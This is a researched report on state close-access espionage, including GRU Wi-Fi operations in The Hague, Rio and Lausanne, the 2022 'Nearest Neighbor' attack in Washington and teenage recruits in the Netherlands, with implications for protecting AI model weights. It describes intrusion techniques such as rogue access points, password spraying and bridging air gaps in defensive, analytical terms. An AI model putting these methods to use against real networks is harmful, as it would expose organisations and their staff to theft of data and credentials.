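# Close-access spying and hardware implants: state operations and what they imply for AI data centers and offices

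## What close-access operations are

A close-access operation is an intelligence operation that depends on being physically near the target or touching its equipment. It may involve a person nearby, such as an officer with a radio receiver in a parked car, or only an object, such as a drone, a doctored cable, or a typewriter with a transmitter inside. The practice is older than computer networks. When few machines had outside connections, a spy service that wanted the contents of an office generally had to get a microphone or camera into it, tamper with something on its way there, or set up in rooms across the street, according to Security Art Work's *Proximity operations in cyberspace* (2024), an article on a Spanish security blog. Services now do most of their computer spying over the internet, which exposes their people to far less danger, and use close access when they can't get in that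 way.

Security Art Work proposes a practical measure of closeness: an attacker is near if the target has a chance to detect or stop him. The distance isn't fixed, but it is usually meters, and a drone can extend it to kilometers. This measure is useful because the risk of being caught in the act is what distinguishes close-access operations from hacking at a desk in another country.

The US military calls some close-access operations "expeditionary cyberspace operations". Its December 2022 doctrine, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Expeditionary Cyberspace Operations* (2023), defines these as operations that require sending cyber forces into the physical world. DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023) quotes the doctrine's reason for having them, which is that some networks are closed or nearly isolated, and remote access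 to them is impossible or undesirable.

### Remote, close and insider access

The National Research Council's *On the Nature of Cybersecurity* (2014), part of a US primer for policymakers, distinguishes remote, close and social access to computer systems. In remote access, the intruder works from a distance, typically over the internet. In close access, someone near the machine installs hardware or software on it, often while posing as a vendor or another friendly party. The council judges this generally more expensive, riskier and harder than remote access. Social access exploits trust between people through recruitment, bribery, blackmail or trickery, so it includes recruited insiders. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, treats anyone with authorized access as an insider, whether or not they know they are doing harm.

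These categories sometimes overlap. The council classifies breaking into a wireless network as remote access, while US prosecutors applied the term "close access" to Russian officers who did this. The prosecutors' term fits better because the officers had to travel to the target's city and stay within radio range, where a local security service could find them.

An employee who plugs in a device for a foreign service is harder to classify. She is an insider because her employer lets her into the room. But the device is an implant, meaning hardware or software secretly added to equipment to collect or pass on information, and it works only through physical contact with the machine. One sensible way to classify the operation is by what collects the information. If she copies files with her own login, it is insider theft. If she only brings in the device, which then works for people outside,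 it is a close-access operation with an insider as courier. The distinction matters in practice because limits on who may open which files do not stop a courier who never opens any.

In 2005, cleaning staff at the London offices of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank attached hardware bugs to computer keyboards, which required access to the desks but not to the bank's systems. The bugs captured passwords that criminals then used in an attempt to steal about $300 million. This account rests on a press report and appears in The Intercept's *Intellipedia* (2019), a leaked page on threats to isolated networks from the wiki that US intelligence agencies share.

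### The techniques, by distance

The main techniques range roughly from those used on the street to those used inside the building. Tampering with a shipment doesn't fit neatly on that scale, because the attacker alters the equipment before it is delivered and may never approach the building.

- Joining a wireless network from outside needs a radio within range of the building, or of a hotel where its staff are staying, and some weakness in the network or in the way people log in to it. It can yield passwords and a working connection to internal systems.
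- Receiving emanations, the unintended radio, electrical, acoustic or optical signals that equipment gives off while it works, needs a sensitive receiver close enough to pick the signal out of the surrounding noise. It can yield whatever the machine is handling at that moment, such as the text on a screen or the keys that a typist presses.
- Illuminating a device with a radio beam needs a transmitter and receiver with a usable path to the room, and often a retroreflector, a small implant that modulates the beam and sends it back. It can yield speech, keystrokes or a screen image.
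- Altering equipment in shipment, which intelligence services call interdiction, needs advance knowledge of an order and a point on the route where someone can open the box and close it again. It can yield an implant that the target's own staff carry past the guards and install.
- Entering the building needs a cover story, a key, a helper or a burglary, and it puts the intruder at the greatest risk of arrest. It can yield copied papers, altered machines, or a new link between networks that the owner had kept apart.

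Few of these methods scale. The National Research Council says that when attackers tamper with machines late in their journey, for instance on a loading dock, the number they can reach depends on how many people they can send. Tampering during design or development reaches many more buyers but gives the attacker little control over where the product ends up. According to The Intercept's Intellipedia page, an adversary must plan carefully to get a doctored product into the intended network. Close access therefore suits a service that already knows which office, official or machine it wants to target.

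### Three problems and the air gap

Every close-access operation has to get near the target, collect information there, and exfiltrate it, which means removing it from the target's premises or network. A small criminal case from Israel illustrates these steps. A man broke into a branch of the Postal Bank in Haifa and installed a wireless device, which let him enter the bank's internal network from a nearby office without returning to the branch. He stole about $90,000, and a court convicted him in 2005.

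The hardest step depends on the technique. With emanations, the equipment broadcasts its own contents, so collection and exfiltration are one step and the only difficulty is getting a receiver close enough. With interdiction, a courier company delivers the attacker's device deep inside a building, and the difficulty is getting the data it collects back out. Spying on a printer through its sound involves both difficulties. According to The Intercept's Intellipedia page, researchers could identify 65 percent of the text a dot-matrix printer produced from its noise alone, but only from two meters away, so a spy would need a microphone in the room and a way to get the recording out.

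An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside. It defeats ordinary remote hacking because it leaves no route for the hacker's commands to enter or for stolen data to leave. According to the wiki page, the one remote path into an isolated network is through the guarded gateways that some organizations build to pass data between networks with different levels of secrecy, though a network with such a gateway is not strictly air-gapped.

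An air gap protects much less against someone nearby, because it only removes network connections, and people, parcels and radio waves don't need those. In a 2004 exercise that the page describes, US Air Force personnel playing infiltrators used fake credentials to walk into the opposing side's headquarters. They installed a device that bridged two physically separate networks, so that their side could get in later from the internet.

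An air gap still makes it harder for a close-access attacker to get data out. An implant in an isolated computer can't send data to its operator unless it has its own transmitter or a person carries the data across the gap. Adding a transmitter has become cheap. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs a research center at RAND, an American policy research institute, described a USB cable on open sale for $180 that hides a storage device and communicates wirelessly with its owner. Nevo had seen no reports of anyone using it in an attack.

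Carrying data across an air gap by hand is less certain to work. In July 2008 an authorized user put a thumb drive into an unclassified computer and then into the US military's secret-level network, infecting it with malware that the wiki page attributes to Russia's Federal Security Service. The malware could copy itself to any drive and try to report back the next time the drive returned to a connected machine. It caused multiple infections on both sides of the gap, but investigators found no evidence that anyone gained control of a classified computer. An ordinary employee had carried the malware across unknowingly, without a spy coming near the computers.

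The wiki page describes attacks that combine an insider, an implant and a remote trigger as the most successful kind against air-gapped systems. It still rates the likelihood of completing one as low, because each added step can fail. That estimate was for classified government networks with strict rules about what may enter the room. An ordinary office has fewer such rules, so an attack there has fewer steps that can fail.

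### Who does the work

Criminals carry out some close-access operations, as the two bank cases show, but states conduct them on an ongoing basis. The two best-documented state organizations structure this work in nearly opposite ways.

The Special Collection Service is a joint unit of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts communications. It works secretly from American embassies and other official buildings abroad. Its leaders described its origin in a 2006 interview for an internal NSA newsletter, which The Intercept published as *The State of Covert Collection* (2019). The CIA and the military had been running separate covert listening programs, and a single embassy sometimes housed two secret facilities at opposite ends of the building. Congress objected to the duplication, and the programs merged in 1979, with more than 40 sites. The director and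 deputy director posts alternate between the two agencies every two years.

In the second part of the interview, also from The Intercept, the leaders said the number of sites peaked at 88 in 1988 and stood at 82 in 2006, including 12 added since the attacks of September 2001. The sites also serve as bases for other work, such as watching hostile services that try to follow CIA officers. By 2005 the service was also analyzing and distributing what it collected, according to an internal note by the NSA's head of signals intelligence that appears in *The Special Collection Service* (Quirk, 2018).

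Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, has used a traveling team for close-access operations, according to US charges announced in October 2018 (Department of Justice, *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*). Hackers in Russia, including members of the GRU's Unit 26165, first tried to steal a target's passwords remotely. If that failed, or if the captured accounts did not give access to the files they wanted, officers flew to the target's location, broke in through Wi-Fi, including hotel Wi-Fi, and handed the connection to colleagues in Russia. These allegations have some independent support. Dutch military intelligence broke up one such operation in The Hague in April 2018 and recovered a laptop whose stored Wi-Fi connections matched earlier trips.

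The Russian and American teams divide labor in a similar way. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* (2018), a blog analysis of the Dutch case, compares the four-man Russian team, in which two officers handled the human side and two were technical operators, with the American units, in which CIA officers arrange physical access and NSA officers supply the interception equipment. Embassy sites and traveling teams differ in their exposure. An embassy site can operate for years under diplomatic protection, but it costs money every year and can reach only nearby targets. The Americans closed their site in Caracas as unnecessary and had to reopen it after Hugo Chávez came to power. A traveling team can go to a particular official's hotel, but it has to carry its equipment across a border and stay with it near the target.

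### How the public knows, and what it misses

Most public information about close-access operations comes from indictments, declassified histories, leaks and defectors. Indictments give names, dates and methods, but only one side's version of events. Declassified histories are often detailed but are released decades later. The largest leak, the NSA documents that the contractor Edward Snowden took in 2013, revealed how such work is organized, and the ANT catalog of spying hardware, published the same year, showed some of the tools. Neither contains much about particular operations. Defectors have described some operations, but outsiders can seldom check their accounts.

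The public record skews toward operations that failed or are old, because prosecutors can charge only what somebody has discovered and governments declassify what no longer hurts them. It leaves out recent, successful operations by services that keep their secrets. Few close-access cyber operations have come to light. Security Art Work calls the Hague case the only one, but the American charges alone describe others in Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne. One American service was running 82 sites in 2006, and very few of their targets have become public. The best known is the German chancellor Angela Merkel.

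Governments also choose whether to publicize an operation. The Dutch released photographs and details of the Hague operation when Western governments had begun to name Russian officers as a deterrent, and in another year they might have kept quiet. The cases that become public also don't give a fair picture of how skilled the operators are. The Russians in The Hague looked careless because their laptop still held old connection logs, but *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* suggests that the GRU considered the Netherlands a low-risk place to work, and that officers in hostile countries would carry less that could identify them.

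The missing cases affect how organizations defend themselves. *A survey and characterization of Close Access Cyberspace Operations* (Villalón-Huerta, Ripoll-Ripoll and Marco-Gisbert, 2024) argues that most organizations do not plan for these operations and underestimate the risk because the operations are less common and less studied than remote ones. The paper is probably right about the neglect, but it is harder to know how much rarer the operations are, since successful ones go uncounted. The gap in the record is not evidence that they are common, either. A tool in a leaked catalog is evidence that an agency could do something, but weak evidence of how often it did.

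### AI companies as targets

None of the cases above involved an AI company, so the argument that such companies are plausible targets rests on what they hold and on how states have behaved toward other well-defended organizations. Above all, they hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo cited 2024 estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and said these figures were rising rapidly. He compared them with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A thief pays only the running cost, escapes the developer's monitoring, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. A rival state would also want the algorithmic insights, the know-how behind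 a model. This know-how is in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and a microphone in a meeting room could pick up some of it. RAND has proposed a series of security levels for weights, the highest of which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. A company working up through these levels will begin by closing its network routes. According to the American charges, the GRU flew officers to its targets when attacks over the network failed.

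## The Russian military team outside the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague, 2018

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) implements the international treaty that bans such weapons. In April 2018, its staff in The Hague were dealing with a suspected chemical attack in Syria and the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer. That month, four serving GRU officers tried to get into the OPCW's Wi-Fi network from a parked car. The Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD) stopped them and sent them home. In October, its director, Onno Eichelsheim, described the operation day by day at a press conference. His account, which appears in the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, is unusually detailed because the officers left their equipment behind.

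### Four days in April

The team flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on Tuesday, April 10, on diplomatic passports, and a Russian embassy employee met them at the airport. Aleksei Morenets and Evgenii Serebriakov were the hackers. Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin were human intelligence support officers, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/887* (2025), which keeps all four under sanctions. The support officers seem to have done the driving and at least some of the scouting. The rental agreement for the team's Citroën C3 listed them as drivers, and pictures on Minin's camera later confirmed that the OPCW was the target.

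The team rented the car on Wednesday and spent that day and Thursday on reconnaissance. They also hid hacking equipment in the trunk and checked into two hotels, one after the other, both next to the OPCW's headquarters, according to the *Indictment* of seven GRU officers in the US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, made public in October 2018.

On Friday, April 13, they parked at the Marriott, whose lot borders the OPCW's premises, with the back of the car facing the OPCW headquarters. An antenna in the trunk, under a jacket, pointed at the building. The equipment was running when the MIVD intervened at 4:45 that afternoon. The Russian officers tried to disable their devices, without much success, and the Dutch escorted them out of the country the same day.

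The team seems to have expected to need longer, since it had booked the car until Monday, April 16, and train tickets to Switzerland for the 17th. Serebriakov's laptop contained searches for a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that works for the OPCW and had analyzed the poison from the Skripal case. The Dutch and American authorities both concluded that the laboratory was the next target.

### What the equipment was for

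The MIVD described the equipment in the trunk as a set for breaking into the OPCW's Wi-Fi networks, identifying their users and intercepting their login data. A common way to do this is with a rogue access point, a transmitter that uses the name of a real Wi-Fi network. Anyone can set one up, and because laptops and phones recognize a network mainly by its name, they may join it by mistake. Everything the device sends and receives then passes through the attacker's equipment. The attacker can relay the traffic to the real internet so that the user notices nothing, while recording who is connected and what they type into a fake login page.

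An attacker in this position can also steer the device to a server that infects it with malware. According to leaked slides, the NSA had a method of this kind, code-named BADDECISION. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* compares it with the Russian setup. Encryption between a device and a website hides much of the content from the attacker, so a captured login may be more useful than intercepted traffic. The attacker can use the login later from another country and look like the employee it belongs to.

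The team could control the equipment in the trunk from an attached laptop or over a 4G connection, so nobody needed to sit in the car while it worked. Serebriakov's backpack held more antennas, signal boosters and a WiFi Pineapple, a device that costs about $100, imitates Wi-Fi networks and is popular with both security testers and criminals.

How the team meant to get from the parking lot into the OPCW's internal network is still unclear. Eichelsheim said the technique was new to his service and did not elaborate. Frank Groenewegen, a security expert quoted in Computer Weekly's *Detail of Dutch reaction to Russian cyber attack made public deliberately*, speculated about an unpublished flaw in the routers or simple password guessing. Because the MIVD interrupted the attempt, nobody outside the GRU knows whether it would have worked or which files the officers' superiors wanted. Eichelsheim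 said the technical evidence could not settle the motive. The planned trip to Spiez makes the Skripal investigation a likely motive, though the OPCW was also dealing with the Syrian case in the same weeks.

### Rio de Janeiro and Lausanne, 2016

The indictment describes earlier trips by the same two hackers. Its charges are unproven, and an American court will probably never test them because the defendants live in Russia. But some of the evidence is physical. Serebriakov's equipment held a photograph that placed him at the Rio Olympics and records of connections to the Wi-Fi at two Lausanne hotels.

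In July 2016 an investigator for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) reported that the Russian state had subverted drug testing around the 2014 Winter Olympics, and sports bodies then barred 111 Russian athletes from the Rio Games. According to the indictment, the GRU sought the anti-doping agencies' files to retaliate and to embarrass athletes from other countries.

Morenets visited Rio from July 10 to 19, before the Games, and returned with Serebriakov from August 13 to 19. A third officer, Ivan Yermakov, supported them remotely. On August 13 and 14, he looked up a hotel chain where Olympic and anti-doping officials were staying. Within minutes, he also researched the Wi-Fi routers that some of its hotels used and how to break into them, including by trying large numbers of passwords.

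If attackers take over the hotel's own router instead of setting up a rogue access point, guests still join the correct network, so even a careful guest has little to notice. The router carries every guest's traffic, and whoever controls it can do roughly what the operator of a rogue access point can do to that traffic. The guest's employer has no say in how well the hotel protects its router.

On August 19, about 15 hours before the two officers left Rio, an anti-doping official of the International Olympic Committee logged into WADA's database from Brazil. The database held drug test results, the whereabouts of nearly 30,000 athletes, and records of medical permission to take otherwise banned substances. The GRU captured the official's username and password and later used them, along with the official's second login, to access the database. It exported data in bulk on August 29 and September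 6, after Morenets and Serebriakov had left Brazil.

The login gave access only to the part of the database that official could see, but this was enough for a publicity campaign. From September 12, a website posing as the work of activist hackers published athletes' medical records, some of them altered. It eventually exposed nearly 250 people from almost 30 countries.

The attempt on the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) was less successful. In mid-August hackers made 24,227 attempts to break into one of its websites by typing database commands into the site's fields. On September 6 they obtained the login of a senior USADA official who was in Rio and had been using hotel Wi-Fi. The login gave them access to a mailbox of more than 90,000 messages. Between September 7 and 14 they tried the same credentials on 33 other USADA systems and failed on every one. The indictment gives no reason. The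 systems may have required a second proof of identity, or the official may have had no access rights to them.

It is also uncertain whether the traveling team was involved in this theft. The official arrived in late August, after the pair's recorded stay had ended. Prosecutors say the Rio trips were meant to gain lasting access to Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials used, so the GRU may have kept control of a hotel network after its officers flew home. But prosecutors do not say how the GRU captured this login, and it could also have used phishing emails, which trick people into giving up their passwords.

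In mid-September WADA held a conference at a hotel in Lausanne. A senior official of the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport, Canada's anti-doping agency, stayed at the hotel and used its Wi-Fi for work. Serebriakov took a room there on September 18, and Morenets took one in a nearby hotel where other anti-doping officials were staying. Prosecutors say that the next day the two men broke into the conference hotel's Wi-Fi network and used it to get into the Canadian official's laptop, where they read the official's email and placed, or tried to place, malware.

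On September 20 the official happened to check the sent folder and found an email that he or she had not written. It was addressed to the chief medical officer of another sports organization, contained what looked like a malicious link, and ended with "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen," a botched imitation of a phone signature. The same day, the hackers began using the official's credentials to move from the laptop into the agency's network in Canada. They stayed there until at least October 24, almost five weeks after the official found the email, when the agency took its network offline. Any organization whose staff log in from hotels, including an AI company, has the same exposure.

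### When the unit sent people

Prosecutors say teams traveled when remote hacking had fallen short, and the Rio case partly fits that pattern. On August 4 the hackers sent phishing emails to eleven WADA employees, and about four clicked the link. A second round on August 9 caught at least one more. The phishing gave the hackers access to staff accounts, and four days later Morenets and Serebriakov were in Rio, where the GRU obtained a login for the athletes' database itself.

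The first Rio trip is harder to explain as a response to failed remote hacking. Morenets arrived on July 10, eight days before the earliest scan of WADA's network in the indictment and more than three weeks before the first phishing emails. The Department of Justice's summary of the case says only that the deployments to Rio were "likely" a result of failed or insufficient remote access. The indictment also doesn't mention any remote attempt on the Canadian agency before Lausanne. A more likely explanation for the timing of both trips is that the Olympics and the conference brought the targeted officials to known hotels on known dates, and the team could have missed them by waiting for phishing to fail.

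Travel was one of several methods the GRU unit used, and it could switch between them or combine them. According to Computer Weekly, British intelligence said the GRU had first tried phishing the OPCW and failed. *The GRU close access operation against the OPCW in perspective* cites a report in the Dutch newspaper NRC that the GRU went back to phishing the OPCW a month after its officers were expelled. The UK government's *Profile* of GRU cyber operations also records attempts to hack two other bodies involved in the Skripal case, the British Foreign Office in March 2018 and the UK's defense laboratory in April. In December 2016 and January 2017, the unit broke into computers at the world football and athletics federations, and prosecutors mention no trip for either.

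The two officers kept the dangerous part of the work short by handing the access to colleagues in Russia. They had booked four nights in Lausanne, but the intrusion that began there lasted about five weeks. In Rio, the bulk exports came ten and eighteen days after the officers left. By the time a victim noticed a problem with its network, the officers who had gained access were probably back in Moscow.

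### How the Dutch found the team

The MIVD noticed the four men on April 11, the day after they landed, during its routine tracking of foreign intelligence services. The watchdog's network played no known part in the discovery. Information from a partner service, which the Dutch Ministry of Defence did not name, then helped the MIVD work out that the men were preparing a close-access operation and what technology they would use. A separate ministry statement, *Russian cyber operation disrupted*, credits the Dutch civilian intelligence service and British counterparts with supporting the MIVD, but doesn't specify whether either supplied that information.

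The Russians may also have given themselves away through their phone calls. NRC reported that a second embassy official involved in the operation was constantly on the phone to Moscow, and journalists inferred that somebody may have intercepted the calls. The MIVD has not confirmed that inference.

No official account reports that the OPCW's own security staff detected anything. They had little time to do so, as the equipment was in use for part of one afternoon, and an antenna that only listens leaves no trace in the network. The Dutch Foreign Ministry briefed the OPCW's Director-General on the day of the press conference, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack* (2018).

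The earlier trips show what can happen when no counterintelligence service is following the officers. The Canadian agency eventually dealt with the intruders in its network, but there is no public sign that anyone identified the officers while they were in Rio or Lausanne. The connection records on Serebriakov's laptop came to light only because the Dutch caught him in The Hague a year and a half later.

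By catching the team early, the Dutch also gave up a chance to learn more about what it was after. Defenders sometimes let an intruder continue under observation for this purpose, but the MIVD chose not to. One possible reason is that the network belonged to an international organization that the Netherlands, as host, had a duty to protect.

### Carelessness and the price of being caught

Many security experts called the operation amateurish, and the evidence the Dutch displayed made this easy to believe. Some of the team's phones had first connected through the Moscow phone mast nearest to Unit 26165's barracks. Morenets was carrying a receipt for a taxi from a street behind those barracks to the airport. The two hackers had consecutive passport numbers. Serebriakov's laptop showed that he had been in Kuala Lumpur in December 2017, in a district with many of the government offices investigating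 the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine.

As precautions, the same men used many separate phones, hid the antenna, and carried their trash out of the hotel to throw it away elsewhere. They had 20,000 euros and 20,000 dollars in cash, which leaves fewer records than a bank card. Erik de Jong of the Dutch security firm Fox-IT told Computer Weekly that the MIVD had presented what went wrong for the attackers but left out what went right.

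Most of these precautions guard against surveillance or against someone tracing the team afterward. They do little once a security service has the officers and their bags, which supports the view that the GRU thought arrest in the Netherlands was unlikely and would do little harm. It had reason to think so, because the pair had worked in at least three other countries without any publicly known trouble. When the officers were caught, they were sent home. States usually expel spies instead of trying them, particularly those under diplomatic cover, partly because they want the same treatment for their own.

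The diplomatic passports make sense on this view, since any protection they gave came from openly tying the officers to a state. Bringing a laptop that held old connection records is harder to justify. The records were of no obvious use in The Hague, and once the Dutch had them, they linked the team to Lausanne and Kuala Lumpur and strengthened an American criminal case. The GRU seems to have judged the danger to its officers about right but badly underestimated how much one captured computer could reveal about the unit's other work.

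### Russia's explanation

Russia denied that the trip was secret. Its Foreign Ministry told the state news agency TASS that the four were technical experts on an open business trip, and that their equipment was for testing the security of computer networks at Russian embassies. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said they had not hidden at the airport, at the hotel or while visiting the embassy. In TASS's *Nothing secret about Russian specialists' Hague trip, Lavrov assures*, he called the trip routine and said the incident had looked like a misunderstanding. He added that neither government had made a formal protest in April.

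Some details are consistent with this account. The officers traveled openly and carried printed images of Russian diplomatic buildings in Geneva and Bern, which an embassy network tester might visit next. But a tester would not need to park beside the OPCW and point a covered antenna at its headquarters. The embassy story also does not explain the research on the Spiez laboratory, or why the same laptop had been at a Lausanne hotel full of anti-doping officials.

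### What became of the officers

The European Union sanctioned all four in July 2020. It has renewed its list of sanctioned hackers several times since, most recently in May 2026 for another year, according to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*. Britain included Serebriakov and Morenets in a further round of sanctions in July 2025, announced in the UK government's *UK sanctions Russian spies at the heart of Putin's malicious regime*.

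Being caught does not appear to have hurt Serebriakov's career. The Council of the European Union stated in May 2025 that he had led Sandworm since spring 2022. Sandworm is the hacking group of another GRU unit, 74455. Western governments blame it for power cuts in parts of Ukraine and for NotPetya, a destructive attack that spread worldwide in 2017. The Council gave no evidence for his appointment. *Razkritje*, a March 2023 article on the Slovenian news site Siol.net, traces the first reports of it to intelligence sources who spoke to the magazine Wired and to phone records that the investigative journalist Christo Grozev bought on the Russian black market. The Council may have relied on these reports or had its own information.

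His former unit has since found ways to watch places without flying anyone there, such as breaking into security cameras near ports and border crossings.

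## How Russia got near its targets without sending officers, 2022 to 2025

In July 2026 Dutch intelligence agencies reported that Russian hackers had broken into internet-connected cameras, a small number of them along military routes in the Netherlands. According to NL Times' *Dutch spy agencies* (2026), this let Russia follow military transport and the equipment on its way to Ukraine. Without the cameras, Russia would have needed an observer near the routes to get the same view.

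In 2022, hackers used someone else's computer in one Washington building to join the Wi-Fi network of another. In 2025, someone allegedly working for Russia tried a simpler method, recruiting a Dutch teenager to carry the equipment past the target.

### The computer across the street

The American security firm Volexity spent about a month and a half in 2022 investigating a hack of a customer in Washington. It published its findings in November 2024 without naming the customer, which it calls Organization A. The hack began shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The hackers apparently wanted data from experts on Ukraine and from projects there, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack*.

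The attackers first obtained three employees' passwords through password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on many accounts. The passwords were not enough to log in to the organization's internet services, which also required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The office Wi-Fi had no such requirement. Volexity, quoted by The CyberWire, wrote that proximity and valid credentials "were the only requirements to connect."

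The hackers had stolen passwords for Organization A's Wi-Fi but were thousands of miles away. So they broke into the network of a second organization across the street and looked for a computer with both a wired connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. They controlled this computer through the wired network and used its adapter to log in to Organization A's Wi-Fi. Volexity named the technique the "Nearest Neighbor Attack."

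The hackers also controlled a system at a third organization nearby and had used it to connect by Wi-Fi to both of the others. One of the neighbors had been easy to enter because its virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff reach the office network from elsewhere, did not require a second factor, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024).

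Volexity and its customer thought they had dealt with the intrusion, and for a month the hackers did nothing visible. The hackers then came back through the guest Wi-Fi. One system was reachable from both this network and the wired one that held the organization's valuable data, though the organization believed the two were completely separate. The hackers got back to the data using an account password that nobody had reset.

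### How firm the attribution is

Volexity attributes the intrusion with high confidence to the group usually called APT28 or Fancy Bear. Western governments identify this group as the GRU's Unit 26165, whose hackers traveled to The Hague in 2018.

Volexity at first had trouble linking the break-in to a known group, because the hackers relied mostly on tools that come with Windows, which many intruders use, and overwrote the files they deleted. It made the link after Microsoft described GooseEgg in April 2024. Hackers who have already broken into a computer use this tool to exploit a flaw in Windows' printing software. The file names and locations in Microsoft's description matched those Volexity had found in Washington, and Microsoft said that only APT28 used the tool.

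The attribution therefore depends heavily on Microsoft being right about who had GooseEgg. Imitation seems unlikely, because Microsoft published its description two years after the intrusion. The choice of target also fits Russian interests in early 2022. But the Dutch had stronger evidence in 2018, when they held the officers' passports, phones and laptop.

The American nonprofit MITRE also lists the case in its public catalog of hacking methods. The entry, *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025), cites only Volexity, so it isn't independent confirmation. It dates the campaign from February 2022 to November 2024, but the end date is probably just the month Volexity published, since the firm investigated in 2022.

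### Close access without anyone nearby

Volexity wrote that the attack "effectively amounts to a close access operation" but without the risk of arrest. The attack fits the definition because it depended on equipment within radio range of the target. It fits less well under Security Art Work's test, which is based on the target's chance of detecting or stopping the attacker. Organization A could notice the connection and cut it off, but guards who traced the signal across the street would have found only a neighbor's computer.

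Sending no officers removes the weakness that ended the operation in The Hague. In Washington there were no officers for a counterintelligence service to track, so it was up to the organizations whose networks the hackers used to detect them.

The hackers tried remote hacking first and turned to close access when that wasn't enough, a pattern similar to the one American prosecutors describe in the GRU's earlier operations. No public evidence shows why they chose the Washington method. They may have learned from the arrests in The Hague, or they may simply have found that the Wi-Fi accepted passwords they already had.

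### Wi-Fi needs the same protection as the internet

Volexity mainly advises treating access to office Wi-Fi with the same care as access to a VPN. Organizations have spent years adding second factors to their internet-facing services or taking those services offline. Many have done less for Wi-Fi, probably because they assumed an outsider would have to come to the building to get within radio range, and somebody might notice.

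The Washington case shows that that check offers little protection when other people's computers are within range. The hackers could try one neighbor after another until they found one with poor security, and Organization A could not control how well its neighbors protected themselves. An office in a dense city block or a shared building has many neighbors within range.

Volexity says the attack worked only because the Wi-Fi lacked a second factor, which is true of the first entry. But the hackers returned through a system that connected the guest network to the wired one, and a second factor on the staff Wi-Fi would not have removed that connection. Volexity therefore also recommends separate environments for Wi-Fi and wired networks. The separation has to cover every machine, because a single computer connected to both networks can undo it.

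A stronger login may not be enough either. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described a set of Wi-Fi attacks called AirSnitch, which work at a lower level than the login. It warns companies not to assume that WPA2- and WPA3-Enterprise, the usual security standards for office Wi-Fi, are robust. The cautious response is to trust a device on the office Wi-Fi no more than one on the internet, and to have each internal service check the user's identity again.

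### Two teenagers in the Netherlands

On September 22, 2025, Dutch police arrested two 17-year-old boys on suspicion of spying. Four days later, prosecutors said that one boy would stay in custody for another two weeks and that the other was under house arrest with an electronic tag. Their spokesperson, Brechtje van de Moosdijk, said the arrests related to laws on state-sponsored interference, according to The Record. She did not name Russia, and she gave no further details because of the suspects' age and the continuing investigation.

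The rest comes from the newspaper De Telegraaf and the father of one of the boys. The father said that a pro-Russian hacker had recruited his son on the messaging app Telegram. In August the boy allegedly carried a Wi-Fi sniffer, a device that detects nearby networks and intercepts data, past the Canadian embassy and the offices of Europol and Eurojust, which coordinate police and prosecutors across the European Union. According to DutchNews' *Two Dutch teens arrested for spying, possibly for Russia* (2025), the police who took the boy away told his father only that it was about "espionage" and "rendering services to a foreign country."

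Press accounts differ on who was behind the assignment. The father spoke of a hacker, while De Telegraaf reported that the boys performed tasks for a Russian intelligence service, according to NL Times' *Two Dutch teens arrested in rare Russian espionage case*. Both could be true, since an intelligence officer can pose as an independent hacker or use one as a go-between. The father isn't a neutral witness, and he may know only what his son and the police told him. The arrests followed a tip from the AIVD, the Dutch civilian intelligence service, so a foreign state's involvement is more plausible.

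No verdict against either boy has become public. One of them was still awaiting trial in June 2026, according to El HuffPost's *Como un Pokémon Go, pero con sistemas de defensa antiaérea*, a Spanish summary of a Financial Times investigation. Experts cited in The Moscow Times' *Netherlands detains 2 teens on suspicion of spying for pro-Russia hackers* (2025) said the boys could face up to eight years in prison under laws the Dutch parliament had strengthened earlier that year.

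Under the new law, prosecutors must prove that a suspect knowingly acted for a foreign state, according to ParlamentníListy.cz's *„Čistka proti špatnému myšlení.“ Politolog varuje* (2026), a Czech summary of a Politico report. This may make convictions hard to get, because a recruiter on Telegram doesn't have to tell anyone whom he works for.

If the allegation about the sniffer is correct, the walk was probably a survey of Wi-Fi networks. Routers broadcast their networks' names and type of protection, and a receiver in a backpack can record these along with where each signal is strong. Encryption should hide most of the content of the traffic. Europol said it had no indication that anyone had compromised its systems, but passive listening leaves no trace, so the walk could still have taken place.

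Such a survey helps an attacker choose a network and a place to attack it from. The hackers in the Washington case collected similar information without anyone walking the area, by having computers they controlled scan for Wi-Fi networks within range. Nobody has shown publicly what the boys' recruiter wanted the data for or whether he received any.

### Recruits for hire

In a March 2026 interview with Politico, a senior Dutch intelligence official contrasted the four GRU officers of 2018 with the people foreign governments use now. He said citizens offer themselves for such tasks for money, adventure or some other reason. ParlamentníListy.cz is a weak source, but a German government campaign warning young people not to become a "disposable agent" points to the same trend.

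According to El HuffPost, Russia recruited local teenagers for sabotage first in Ukraine and later in other European countries. Iran has used similar methods in Israel. Recruiters look for boys who play video games and have some computer skills, approach them on gaming platforms or the chat service Discord, and usually offer cryptocurrency. The jobs start simple and get harder, so a recruit may not realize when he has started committing crimes.

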